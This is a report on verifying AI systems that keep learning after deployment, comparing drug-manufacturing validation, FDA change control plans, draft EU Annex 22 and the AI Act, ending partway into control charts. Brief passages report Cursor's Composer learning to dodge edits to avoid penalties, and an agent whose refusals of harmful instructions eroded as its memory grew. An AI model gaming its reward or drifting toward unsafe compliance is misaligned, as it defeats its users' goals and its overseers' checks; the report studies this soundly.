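# Continued Verification of AI Systems That Keep Learning After Deployment

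## Learning after deployment and the manufacturing idea of validation

Continued verification means checking, for as long as a process is in use, that it still performs as it did in its acceptance tests. The term comes from drug manufacturing, where a factory may run one process for many years while its materials, machines and staff change. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a related problem. Their tests before release show how a system behaves at that time, but continually learning systems keep changing in use as new data alter their behaviour. Each change takes such a system further from the version that passed the tests.

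The opposite of such a system is a locked model. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource, distinguishes the two by their outputs. When a model learns continually, the same input may produce one output before a change and another after it. The glossary entry also assumes a "defined learning process" that somebody designed and checks, which some systems that change in use lack.

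### How a deployed system keeps learning

The most direct way for a deployed system to keep learning is to update its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Tab model several times a day using its users' reactions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests daily. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the scoring: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show only suggestions above that threshold. This kind of training, reinforcement learning, requires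 reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each version to collect the data for the next, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; dated to March 2026 by Daily Dose of Data Science) describes a cycle of about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights, runs the new version against its test suites and releases it if no result is significantly worse. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent.

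Most weight updates come more slowly. Providers update deployed large language models centrally every few weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). In industry, companies commonly retrain models on a schedule or whenever enough new data have come in. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that support machine maintenance at Bosch, across 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration required a model update, while the old ones stayed in production. Keeping all the past sensor data and retraining on everything is often infeasible at that volume, and training on the new data alone causes forgetting, in which adjustments that fit the new cases overwrite what the model had learned about the old ones. Methods designed to limit forgetting lowered cost-related indicators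 by more than 40 per cent against the alternatives. Verification can miss forgetting if it tests an updated model only on the new product, because the model can pass all of those tests and still fail on an old product.

A system can also learn without any change to its weights. Many AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) keep notes from earlier work and consult them later. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks, each attempted four times. After every attempt, the agent wrote a short rule into its memory. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never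 solved. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for the company that makes the memory system, and the test design favors it, because a correction from one attempt could apply directly to the next attempt at the same task. Even with these reservations, the result matters for verification because the agent's behavior changed greatly while its model file stayed the same.

Tablan and colleagues present frozen weights as an advantage partly because each weight update requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. But changes to an agent's memory may also need testing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that modify themselves through experience, reports that one coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 per cent after it had accumulated memory, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Weight updates and memory can also interact.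 *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that weight updates can refine how an agent uses the experience it has retained.

Two other situations look much the same to a user. In the first, a locked model's results get worse because the world around it has changed. In the second, a vendor replaces a hosted model, and a business that built a product on the old model may suddenly find a new one answering its customers. The old model did not learn from the business's data; the vendor trained and tested the new one elsewhere. For the business, this is still an update, meaning a change to the learned part of the system that reaches users, and the business often has no say in the change or its timing.

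### What can drift

Drift is a sustained change over time, and the term is of little use unless it is clear what is changing. The inputs may change, as when a model that reads chest X-rays at one hospital starts to receive images from a new scanner or from an older group of patients. FDA calls this data drift and lists differences in medical practice, patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among its causes.

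The correct answers may also change while the inputs look the same. Suppose a bank lets staff grant refunds of up to £50 without a supervisor, then raises the limit to £100. A customer's request for £80 reads as it did last month, but the right response is now different. Machine-learning researchers often call this concept drift, but they use the term loosely. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, applies it to changing data distributions in general.

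Lastly, the system's own behaviour may drift, so that it responds differently to the same request even though the right answer has not changed. This happened with Composer. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, and the editing rate began to fall steeply. Jackson and colleagues report that they caught the problem through monitoring, and they then changed the reward.

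An agent's memory can also drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In semantic drift, repeated summarising moves stored facts away from the truth. In procedural drift, the agent settles into a poor routine, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple software call. In goal drift, accumulated biases pull the agent away from its original instructions. The paper proposes estimating semantic drift at time T as the distance between numerical representations of the current memory, E(M_T), and of a trusted reference record. This takes little computation, but it measures changes in the stored text, and a large change in wording may not affect what the agent does.

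A locked model's inputs can drift, and so can the correct answers, but its own behaviour cannot, apart from the random variation that many language models show between runs. Its old test results therefore still describe the model, though the test cases may no longer resemble the work. With a continually learning system, the results on those same cases may no longer hold. The causes of a decline in performance are also hard to tell apart in service, because the agent may have a contaminated memory, a different stream of inputs, or both. *Remembering More, Risking More* addresses this by keeping the test situations fixed and varying only how much experience the agent has accumulated beforehand.

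Behavioural drift can also be sudden. In one scenario in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, which suggests that a particular incident in its experience triggered the collapse. With monthly checks, such a change could easily go undetected for weeks.

### What manufacturers mean by validation

In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare candidate models and choose settings. They are done with it once they have picked a model. In manufacturing, validation covers much more. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), the agency's guidance for makers of human and animal drugs, defines it as collecting and evaluating data, from design through commercial production, to establish "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Manufacturers validate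 the process rather than any one batch, and they have to keep collecting evidence for as long as production continues.

The reason for this emphasis is that inspecting the finished product is not enough, since a laboratory tests only a few tablets and patients take the others. McNally notes in *State of Control Over the Lifecycle and Process Validation*, a set of FDA slides, that a single test result does not transfer to all the untested units in a batch. Confidence in those units has to come from knowing how the process varies. US law requires drug makers to validate their processes, but the guidance only recommends ways to do so, and it does not cover medical devices. None of this was written for learning systems, but AI developers can borrow the reasoning.

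FDA divides validation into three stages. In the first, process design, the manufacturer works out how the commercial process will run and which inputs affect the product, often through planned experiments that vary several factors together. The manufacturer uses this knowledge to develop a control strategy, which may reduce variation in the inputs, adjust for it during production, or both. FDA concedes that manufacturers generally don't know at this stage the full range of variation that commercial production will bring.

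Process qualification then tests the design under real conditions. The manufacturer first shows that the building, utilities and equipment are fit for purpose, then makes commercial batches with the actual plant, staff and procedures. A written protocol sets the sampling plan, statistical methods and acceptance criteria beforehand, and sampling is heavier than in routine production. In the final report, the manufacturer must state clearly whether the process met its conditions and is in a state of control. Sales start only after this stage succeeds, except in rare cases such as a shortage of a medically necessary drug.

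The third stage, continued process verification, lasts for the rest of the product's commercial life. Its goal is continual assurance that the process remains in what FDA calls "a state of control (the validated state)". Staff collect data on materials, process and product, look for trends, and keep sampling at the heavier rate until they have enough data to estimate normal variation. They also watch complaints, deviation reports and the condition of the equipment. If they want to change the process, they must document the change and the reasons for it, and the quality unit must approve it before it takes effect. Depending on what the change might do to the product, the manufacturer may have to go back to design and qualification. (For AI in medical devices, regulators have a way to settle part of this beforehand, the predetermined change control plan.)

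FDA's parenthesis equates the state of control with the validated state. For AI, it helps to separate whether the controls in place give continuing assurance from whether documented evidence supports the claim that the system is fit for its intended use. A team might monitor a model closely while its documented evidence still describes an earlier version.

Before 2011, much of the industry treated validation as a single event that required three good batches in a row. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* rejects any such formula, says that no rule sets a minimum number of batches, and acknowledges that the agency's own earlier wording helped spread the idea. Three good batches are weak evidence on their own. A process that spoils one batch in five has a 51 per cent chance of producing three good ones in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 95 per cent confidence,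 three successes out of three cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Where three batches were persuasive, it was because of everything else the manufacturer knew about the process.

The practice of validating a process with three batches has continued even though the rule has ended. ISPE's *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a review by practitioners in the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, notes that many national markets still expect three batches, and that companies that use a risk analysis to set the number will often do extra development work rather than make a fourth. An AI developer who runs a test suite once and files the result is also relying on a one-time validation.

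### Usual variation and acceptable variation

No process gives identical results every time. Common-cause variation comes from the many small influences always present in a process, such as slight differences in the moisture of a powder. Special-cause variation comes from a particular source outside that normal pattern, such as a scale that has lost its calibration. In an AI system, accuracy measured on a few hundred cases will differ from week to week simply because the cases differ, which is common-cause variation. A data feed that starts to deliver temperatures in the wrong units is a special cause.

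The response to a special cause is to find and remove it, but common-cause variation has no single source, so reducing it means changing the process itself. An operator who adjusts the machine after every slightly low reading is reacting to noise and will usually increase the variation. FDA therefore wants procedures that guard against both overreacting to individual events and missing a real change.

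Control charts help staff to tell the two apart. They plot a measurement over time between control limits, which a statistician calculates from the past variation of the process itself. Specification limits are based on what the product must achieve for its use. The usual range of a measurement may therefore differ from the acceptable range.

McNally shows a chart whose title describes the process as in control and out of specification. The average is 100.96, the control limits are 89.16 and 112.77, and two more lines at 95 and 105 evidently mark the specification. If the values follow a normal distribution, the control limits imply a standard deviation of about 3.9, and roughly one value in five will fall outside the specification. Waiting for an alarm would be useless, because these failures come from the normal variation of the process and not from a special cause.

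A model can also meet its requirement while its performance is changing. Suppose a hospital model that sorts incoming cases by urgency must catch at least 90 per cent of the urgent ones. If it catches between 95 and 97 per cent each week and then 92 per cent each week for a month, it still meets the requirement, but something has changed. Until somebody knows what, the earlier record is a poor guide to next month. ISPE makes the same distinction for factories, where an operation can be out of trend without being out of specification. A second hospital's model that catches 84 to 86 per cent every week would be stable but would fail the requirement every time.

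### Verifying something that should change

All of these procedures are based on the assumption that the process should stay as it was when the manufacturer qualified it. The manufacturer can still improve the process, but must make each change separately, with a written reason and an approval. People build a continually learning system so that it will change without waiting for either.

The closest thing to a self-adjusting system in the 2011 guidance is process analytical technology, in which instruments measure the material during production and a control loop adjusts the processing conditions in response. FDA accepts such processes and says that qualification should then focus on the measurement system and the control loop. For AI, this suggests validating the mechanism that changes the model as well as each version it produces. The comparison is limited, though, because the factory's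 loop keeps the output constant, and anyone can check that output against a target written down in advance. Cursor's loop is meant to change the model's output, and the Composer case shows that the target itself, the reward, can be wrong.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, argues that the main constraint on continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, all of which refer to a particular set of weights. If the weights change, those documents strictly describe a different model.

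It is also not always clear which changes are faults. Cursor wanted Composer to ask questions when a prompt was ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing, so some fall in the editing rate could have been an improvement. Control limits calculated from the previous month's rate would have flagged welcome and harmful falls in the same way.

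## What current rules accept as a validated state

To call a learning system validated, a team has to know what the evidence covers. It may cover a frozen model, meaning one particular set of weights. It may cover the procedure that produces and tests updates, whichever model results, or a range of behaviour within which the system is free to change. Or it may cover the whole process, including people and monitoring, for as long as new data keep showing that the process is in control. If a team retrains a model overnight, the evidence for yesterday's frozen model no longer describes the model in use, but the evidence for a procedure that allows overnight retraining is unaffected.

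Four documents come close to these answers, and they differ in legal weight. One is a European draft on AI in medicine manufacturing, and another is non-binding US guidance on medical devices. The third, the EU's AI Act, is law, but its relevant duties do not apply yet. The fourth is a 2008 international guideline on drug quality that was not written with learning systems in mind. All four are evidence of what regulators say they will accept, but not that an accepted system keeps working. A coding assistant such as Cursor's Tab, which changes several times a day, would normally fall under none of them.

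### The frozen model

The clearest case for freezing models is *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft that would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates, consulted on its draft together with the European Commission. The annex covers machine-learning models in critical applications, where a model directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects broken tablets would presumably count.

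Only static models qualify. The scope section describes these as models that "do not adapt their performance during use by incorporating new data". Dynamic models, which learn continuously and automatically during use, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". PIC/S uses the same words to exclude models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, as well as generative AI and large language models. A factory may use such models in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs.

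The glossary gives a second definition of a static model, as a frozen one whose parameters "have been finally set". The two definitions agree for most factory models but conflict for an agent with a memory. Its weights never change, so it is static under the glossary. But its stored experience can change its performance a great deal, as Tablan and colleagues found with their banking agent, so it is dynamic under the scope section. The rule about identical outputs would currently exclude most such agents anyway, but if the drafters relax it, they will have to choose between the definitions.

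The draft counts a model as dynamic only if it learns "automatically". Suppose a team collects production data for three months, retrains its tablet model, tests the new version and installs it by hand. That model is not dynamic, because each version is frozen while it runs. The draft therefore leaves room for a factory to learn from live data, as long as people intervene between the learning and the use.

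Before any test, an expert in the manufacturing process has to describe the model's intended use, including the common and rare variations in its input data. Where relevant, the expert divides these inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. The metrics and acceptance criteria may differ between subgroups, and they also need approval before testing begins. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so a factory has to measure that performance if it hasn't already, for example by finding out how many broken tablets its inspectors catch.

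This "no decrease" clause is clear for the first model but unclear for the one that replaces it. Suppose inspectors catch 92 per cent of broken tablets, the first model catches 97 per cent and a retrained version catches 94. The factory may install the retrained version if "the process it replaces" still means the inspectors, but not if it now means the first model. On the first reading, a series of updates could lose all of the first model's improvement over the inspectors without breaking the rule.

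After acceptance, the model, the computer system around it and the process it serves all go under change control. Staff must document any change to them, including changes to the physical objects the model examines, and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. PIC/S wants a full justification for any decision not to retest. Staff must also apply configuration control, with measures to detect unauthorised changes.

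Under the draft, factories should still monitor a frozen model's performance regularly to catch changes in the system. PIC/S gives a change in lighting as an example. Factories should also check regularly whether the inputs still fall within the range the expert described, using defined metrics for input drift. If a factory has tested the model less because a person makes the final decision, it should keep records of that person's review. In some cases, the person may need to check every output.

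The argument for freezing a model is that its test results continue to apply to the model in use. An inspector only has to check whether the running model is identical to the tested one, without judging how large an update was or whether last year's results still hold. Freezing also puts the burden of justifying a change on the people who want it. It is the strictest answer to the concern in *In-Cell Learning* about certificates that refer to weights no longer in use.

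However, a factory that rents a hosted model may be unable to freeze it, because it may be unable to stop the supplier from replacing it. PIC/S expects the same documentation whether a factory trains its own model or buys one from a supplier.

The pharmaceutical industry objected most strongly to the exclusions. ISPE (2025) asked for dynamic models to be allowed in critical applications where rigorous evaluation and risk management justify them, and warned that a static-only rule would restrict innovation. Its stronger argument is that risk comes in degrees, and that existing quality guidance already sorts models into three levels of impact on the product. The draft divides uses only into critical and non-critical and doesn't define "direct impact", so a cautious company may treat almost everything as critical.

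ISPE is right about the definition, but its comments on the main question are weaker. It asks regulators to set expectations for learning models without offering evidence that any control has kept such a model safe in a factory. It mentions "appropriately self-validating models" as a future technology. The draft's own monitoring clauses give a better reason to doubt the static-only rule. A frozen model gets worse when its inputs move away from its training data, and PIC/S knows this because it asks factories to watch for it. Freezing the model removes one source of drift but makes the factory slower to respond to the others.

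### Europe reconsiders the exclusion

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). At a conference in Copenhagen in April, EMA's Brendan Cuddy described one of the main themes of the comments. Many respondents did not want the annex to prohibit particular technologies outright and preferred rules that depend on the use, the controls and the oversight (Paris, 2026, in *European GMP Regulations*).

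At the same conference, Kevin O'Donnell, an inspector at Ireland's medicines regulator, said that AI models will very probably need updating with use and time, and that companies' systems for managing change will need updating too. A ban does not remove that difficulty. Marcel Hoefnagel, who assesses medicines for the Dutch regulator, added that reviewers have to understand how a company manages the drift of an AI application. Neither was stating an official position in the panel, which Potter summarises in *Innovating Regulation*.

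EMA then held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review their contributions in private on the second. The workshop questions, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, show that the matter was still open. EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what "the validation paradigm for adaptive models" should be. It asked how guardrails (controls meant to prevent or contain bad outputs) can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

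EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gives its longest slot to validation and lifecycle management, with 75 minutes for the presentation and 20 for questions. Industry associations, including ISPE, supplied the speakers for all six topics. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but the speakers presenting the options came from the side that wants the exclusions loosened, which is worth remembering when the workshop's conclusions appear.

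Annex 22 had no final text in early November 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, put publication in early 2027, and Pharmaceutical Online's 4 November column, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, still treated the annex as a consultation draft. So the proposed ban on learning models does not yet bind any factory, and its drafters are reconsidering it.

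### The procedure that produces updates

By contrast, American regulators of medical devices ask the manufacturer to describe future changes in advance, approve how it will make and test them, and then let it proceed. Manufacturers usually have to go back to FDA when they make a significant change to a device, but a 2022 law gave the agency the authority to accept a plan instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

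A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the characteristics and performance the changed device must have. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release those changes. FDA's December 2024 text divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Each listed change needs its own methods and measures in the protocol. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

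Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release an update if the change is in the plan's description, was made by the methods in the protocol, and produced results that meet the performance specifications. The manufacturer records the change in its quality system. If an update doesn't meet these conditions, the ordinary rules apply, and FDA staff told manufacturers at a January 2025 webinar that in most cases this will mean a new submission.

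A bedside monitor that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating might have a plan that allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still catches at least as many real emergencies as the authorised version. A retrained version that meets both conditions can be released without review. A version that has fewer false alarms but misses more emergencies fails the specification and is outside the plan. If the developer discovers that the software can also predict an emergency 20 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, that claim is outside the plan too, however well the software performs, because the plan didn't describe it.

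Under the guidance, a plan may cover changes that the software makes automatically as well as changes that need a person's decision. The manufacturer should identify which are which and state whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals. In principle, a device could therefore keep learning in use with FDA's agreement, whereas draft Annex 22 rules out such learning for critical work in a medicine factory. But each automatic change must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test it by a method written beforehand, so a device that learns from new data without limits on what may change would not qualify. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

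Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission. FDA authorises the plan for a specific version of the device, so a manufacturer that wants to make a significant change outside the plan must seek authorisation for the modified device and establish the plan again. The plan is optional, and a manufacturer without one can keep submitting its changes one at a time.

Validating a procedure is attractive because it fixes the tests before anyone knows the results. A developer who has spent months on an update will be tempted to find a measure on which it looks good, and a protocol agreed with the regulator prevents this. Validating a procedure also lets improvements reach patients sooner, and it resembles what FDA already accepts for self-adjusting factory equipment.

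FDA approves the protocol before the updates exist. Its reviewers can judge whether the protocol is sensible, but they cannot see the data on which the manufacturer will retrain in two years, or know whether the test cases will still resemble the patients by then. A procedure can also miss a fault that nobody thought to test for. Composer's developers ran every new version through test suites before release, but they still relied on monitoring to notice that the model had begun to avoid making edits. Bio-creep can also occur even when each update is properly tested, because a series of small, acceptable losses can add up to a large one.

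FDA has partly guarded against this by fixing the point of comparison. The impact assessment must support the claim that the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the version without any of the changes, not just the version before the last update. A similar rule applies between products. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that FDA reviewed, before those changes. Otherwise, a decline in the safety or effectiveness of one company's device could lower the standard for another's.

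Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), examined AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 such devices, 43 (5.4 per cent) had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

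This figure shows that the most developed official method for approving a changing AI system still has a short track record. It does not show that the other 751 devices never change. Some manufacturers may not want to update their models, others may make only changes too small to need FDA review, and others may prefer to submit each change. Dabek and colleagues counted plans but did not follow the updates made under them, so the figure is not evidence that the plans fail. They see low use as a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers remain. The period includes almost two years before the final guidance existed, so later cohorts may look different.

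The public part of that record is incomplete as well. It included a list of modifications for 90 per cent of the authorised plans, a protocol for 83 per cent, a plan for notifying users for 74 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. These figures cover only what manufacturers and the agency made public, so FDA may have seen the missing parts. But for more than a quarter of the devices, hospitals cannot look up what might go wrong with a planned update.

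### A range of permitted behaviour

A regulator could also consider a system validated as long as its behaviour stays within approved limits, however it changes and however many updates it receives. This idea is familiar in medicine manufacturing. McNally quotes the EU's definition of process validation, which refers to a process "operated within established parameters" and so allows some freedom within them. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines, goes further in its guideline Q8, which describes a design space. This is a set of combinations of material properties and machine settings for which the manufacturer has demonstrated good quality. Only moving outside the design space counts as a change.

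For AI, the nearest equivalent is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), the provider must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

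The Act expressly allows for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The provision resembles an American plan in that changes must be anticipated. But the changes it covers include changes in performance, so a provider can declare how far it expects accuracy to move, and the Act does not require it to list every update.

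Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and learns each month from recruiters' decisions. In the first assessment, the company declares the monthly learning, the accuracy it expects and the largest difference between men and women it will tolerate. Updates within those limits need no new assessment. If learning from an employer's data makes the software behave in an unforeseen way that breaches the Act's requirements, the change is a substantial modification. Selling the software for choosing which employees to promote is also a substantial modification, because it changes the software's purpose. An unplanned update that affects neither compliance nor purpose is not substantial under the definition, though the provider will usually be the one to decide whether compliance is affected.

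Article 15(4) adds a duty that applies only to systems that keep learning after deployment. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). For example, a lender's model is trained on repayment data only from applicants it approved. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, it will never receive the data that would correct the mistake, and each round of learning may reinforce it. The Act requires suitable measures against such loops but does not specify them.

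These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley records, and postponed them. According to another law firm, Garrigues, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review includes credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure in the first group and medical devices and machinery in the second. There is therefore no practice yet to show how much change a provider can declare in advance before the authorities object.

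For learning systems, a permitted range has two advantages over the other answers. It concerns what users care about, since an applicant is affected by the ranking and has no interest in the weights behind it. It also remains practical when a model changes every few hours, because the same limit on behaviour applies to every version. A rule that treats each version as a separate event soon becomes unworkable at that pace.

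But a range has to be measurable, and the comparison with a factory is weak here. A tablet press has a handful of settings, and planned experiments can show how they interact. A language model accepts any text, so no set of measurements describes all of its behaviour. It may stay within every declared limit and still get worse on requests that nobody measured. The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which refused fewer harmful instructions as its memory grew, would have stayed within any range defined only by coding success. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, and a provider that wants few interruptions has a reason to declare a wide range.

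### Continuing evidence that the process is in control

ICH's guideline Q10, on quality systems for medicines, defines a process as being in a state of control when its controls consistently give assurance that it will keep performing well and that the product will stay good. This definition does not tie the evidence to one version of the process, so it can still apply after the process changes. Because FDA describes the state of control as "the validated state", the definition also bears on what counts as validated, at least for medicines.

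Q10 also sets continual improvement as an objective, alongside a state of control. A company is supposed to reduce variation and adopt better methods while keeping its controls in place. Evidence of continued control includes complaints, rejected products, recalls and audit findings. McNally regards this evidence as valuable but too late to improve the products that led to it.

Some versions of the idea come closer to a learning system. ICH offers continuous process verification as an alternative approach to validation, in which the manufacturer monitors and evaluates the process all the time. An ASTM standard describes continuous quality verification, in which the manufacturer also adjusts the process as necessary. Cursor does much the same with the models in its products, except that the manufacturer's adjustments are meant to bring its product back to a known target.

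The best argument for continuing evidence is that some failures are invisible in any single result. In the Pharmaceutical Online column, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from factory procedure. The tool read each report, asked a few questions and proposed a level of risk, and the quality team approved every classification. Months later, a review sorted the classifications by site and found that one site had no deviations classified as high risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it did not find them, rated the site's deviations low or medium risk, including some that should have been rated high.

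Nothing in the column suggests that the tool had changed, so a rule requiring a frozen model would not have prevented the error. The people who checked each output did not prevent it either, and only the accumulated results revealed it. The client afterwards required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. One consultant's account of one client is thin evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why approving each output as plausible does not prove that the tool is under control.

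Still, continuing evidence is hard to rely on alone. It arrives after the system has acted, and it is a serious problem if the system misclassifies deviations for several months before anyone discovers the mistake. More fundamentally, a state of control requires someone to know how the system normally behaves, and a system that updates every five hours may never be stable long enough for anyone to learn this.

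The same problem affects sampling. FDA advises sampling heavily at first and then less, and McNally applies this to significantly changed processes as well as new ones. A company that counts every update as a significant change would have to keep sampling heavily forever, while one that counts none would be relying on measurements from a system it no longer runs. US rules also require drug makers to review at least once a year whether a product's specifications or procedures need changing. At one cycle every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions between two such reviews.

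Continuing evidence can maintain a validated state, but somebody must first decide that the system is good enough to start using. Q10 assumes that this decision has been made, because it belongs to a system in which a regulator has already approved the product. The other three answers also depend on continuing evidence. Draft Annex 22 adds monitoring to its frozen models, and an American plan or a European declaration of expected performance would be of little use if nobody checked what the system did afterwards.

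### What the documents leave to the statistician

All four documents are much firmer about who must write things down than about numbers. PIC/S calls for test data "sufficient in size" to calculate the metrics with adequate statistical confidence, for the whole test and for every subgroup, but it sets no level of confidence. That level affects how much data a factory needs. Suppose a tablet model must catch at least 95 per cent of broken tablets. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the factory needs 59 broken tablets and a model that misses none of them, since a model that caught exactly 95 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a result (0.95 to the power of 59). At 90 per cent confidence, 45 tablets with no misses are enough. Allowing one miss at 95 per cent confidence raises the number to 93. With five subgroups and one miss allowed in each, the factory needs 465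 broken tablets, which may take a long time to collect if it breaks few.

The "no decrease" clause has a similar gap. The performance of both the model and the inspectors is estimated from samples. If the inspectors caught 46 of 50 broken tablets and the model caught 47, the difference is one tablet and could easily be luck. PIC/S does not say whether a higher score is enough or whether the factory must show that the difference is larger than chance would explain. It asks factories to record how many times they have used each set of test data, which is sensible, because a team that keeps choosing the version with the best score on the same cases will gradually fit its model to them. But it does not limit the number of uses.

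FDA leaves the performance criteria to the manufacturer's plan and the judgement of its reviewers. This is reasonable for an agency that regulates products as different as ventilators and skin-lesion software, but the guidance therefore sets no general rule for how much worse an update may be and still count as equal, or for how to divide the chance of a wrong approval across a long series of updates. The AI Act uses even looser wording, such as "as far as possible" for feedback loops.

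The rules for medicines come closest to naming methods. FDA recommends quantitative, statistical methods whenever appropriate and feasible, and US regulations require manufacturers to derive their limits for material still in production from earlier acceptable averages and estimates of variability, where possible. McNally lists control charts and capability analysis among the tools, refers to outside standards that "may be useful" and stresses that companies need staff trained to choose between them. None of these sources specifies how far an average must move before a chart should signal, how long a delay is acceptable or how many false alarms are too many. Draft Annex 22 is no more specific, since monitoring should happen "regularly" and each factory defines its own drift metrics. A manufacturer could satisfy that clause with a monthly check that takes six months to detect a serious decline.

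## How control charts detect a shift, and how quickly

For a process that is meant to stay the same, a statistician can calculate in advance how long a control chart will probably take to detect a shift. The measure is the average run length, the mean number of observations before the chart signals. When nothing has changed, this is the average time to a false alarm. After a shift, it is the average delay in detecting it, which depends on the size of the shift. Narrower control limits shorten both times, so comparing the delays of two charts means little unless their false alarms are about equally rare.

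### Three charts

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) dates control charts to 1924, when Walter Shewhart introduced them at AT&T. A Shewhart chart plots each measurement separately and signals when one falls outside the limits μ ± 3σ, where μ is the process mean and σ is its standard deviation. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside these limits by chance with a probability of 0.0027, which produces a false alarm about once in 370 points. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean. Each point then has a 2.28 per cent chance of crossing it, so the chart takes about 44 points on average to signal.

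The chart is slow because it judges every point alone. Twenty slightly high points in a row are strong evidence of a shift, but none of them triggers a signal if each is inside the limits. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds such evidence up. It converts each measurement x to standard deviations from the mean, y = (x − μ)/σ, and then updates a running total:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + y − k)

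The chart signals when the total C exceeds a threshold h. A second total detects falls in the same way. The constant k, called the allowance, keeps ordinary variation from building up. While the process is unchanged, y averages zero, so C tends to lose k with every point and keeps returning to zero. With k = 0.5 and an upward shift of one standard deviation, C gains 0.5 per point on average and takes about ten points to reach h = 5.

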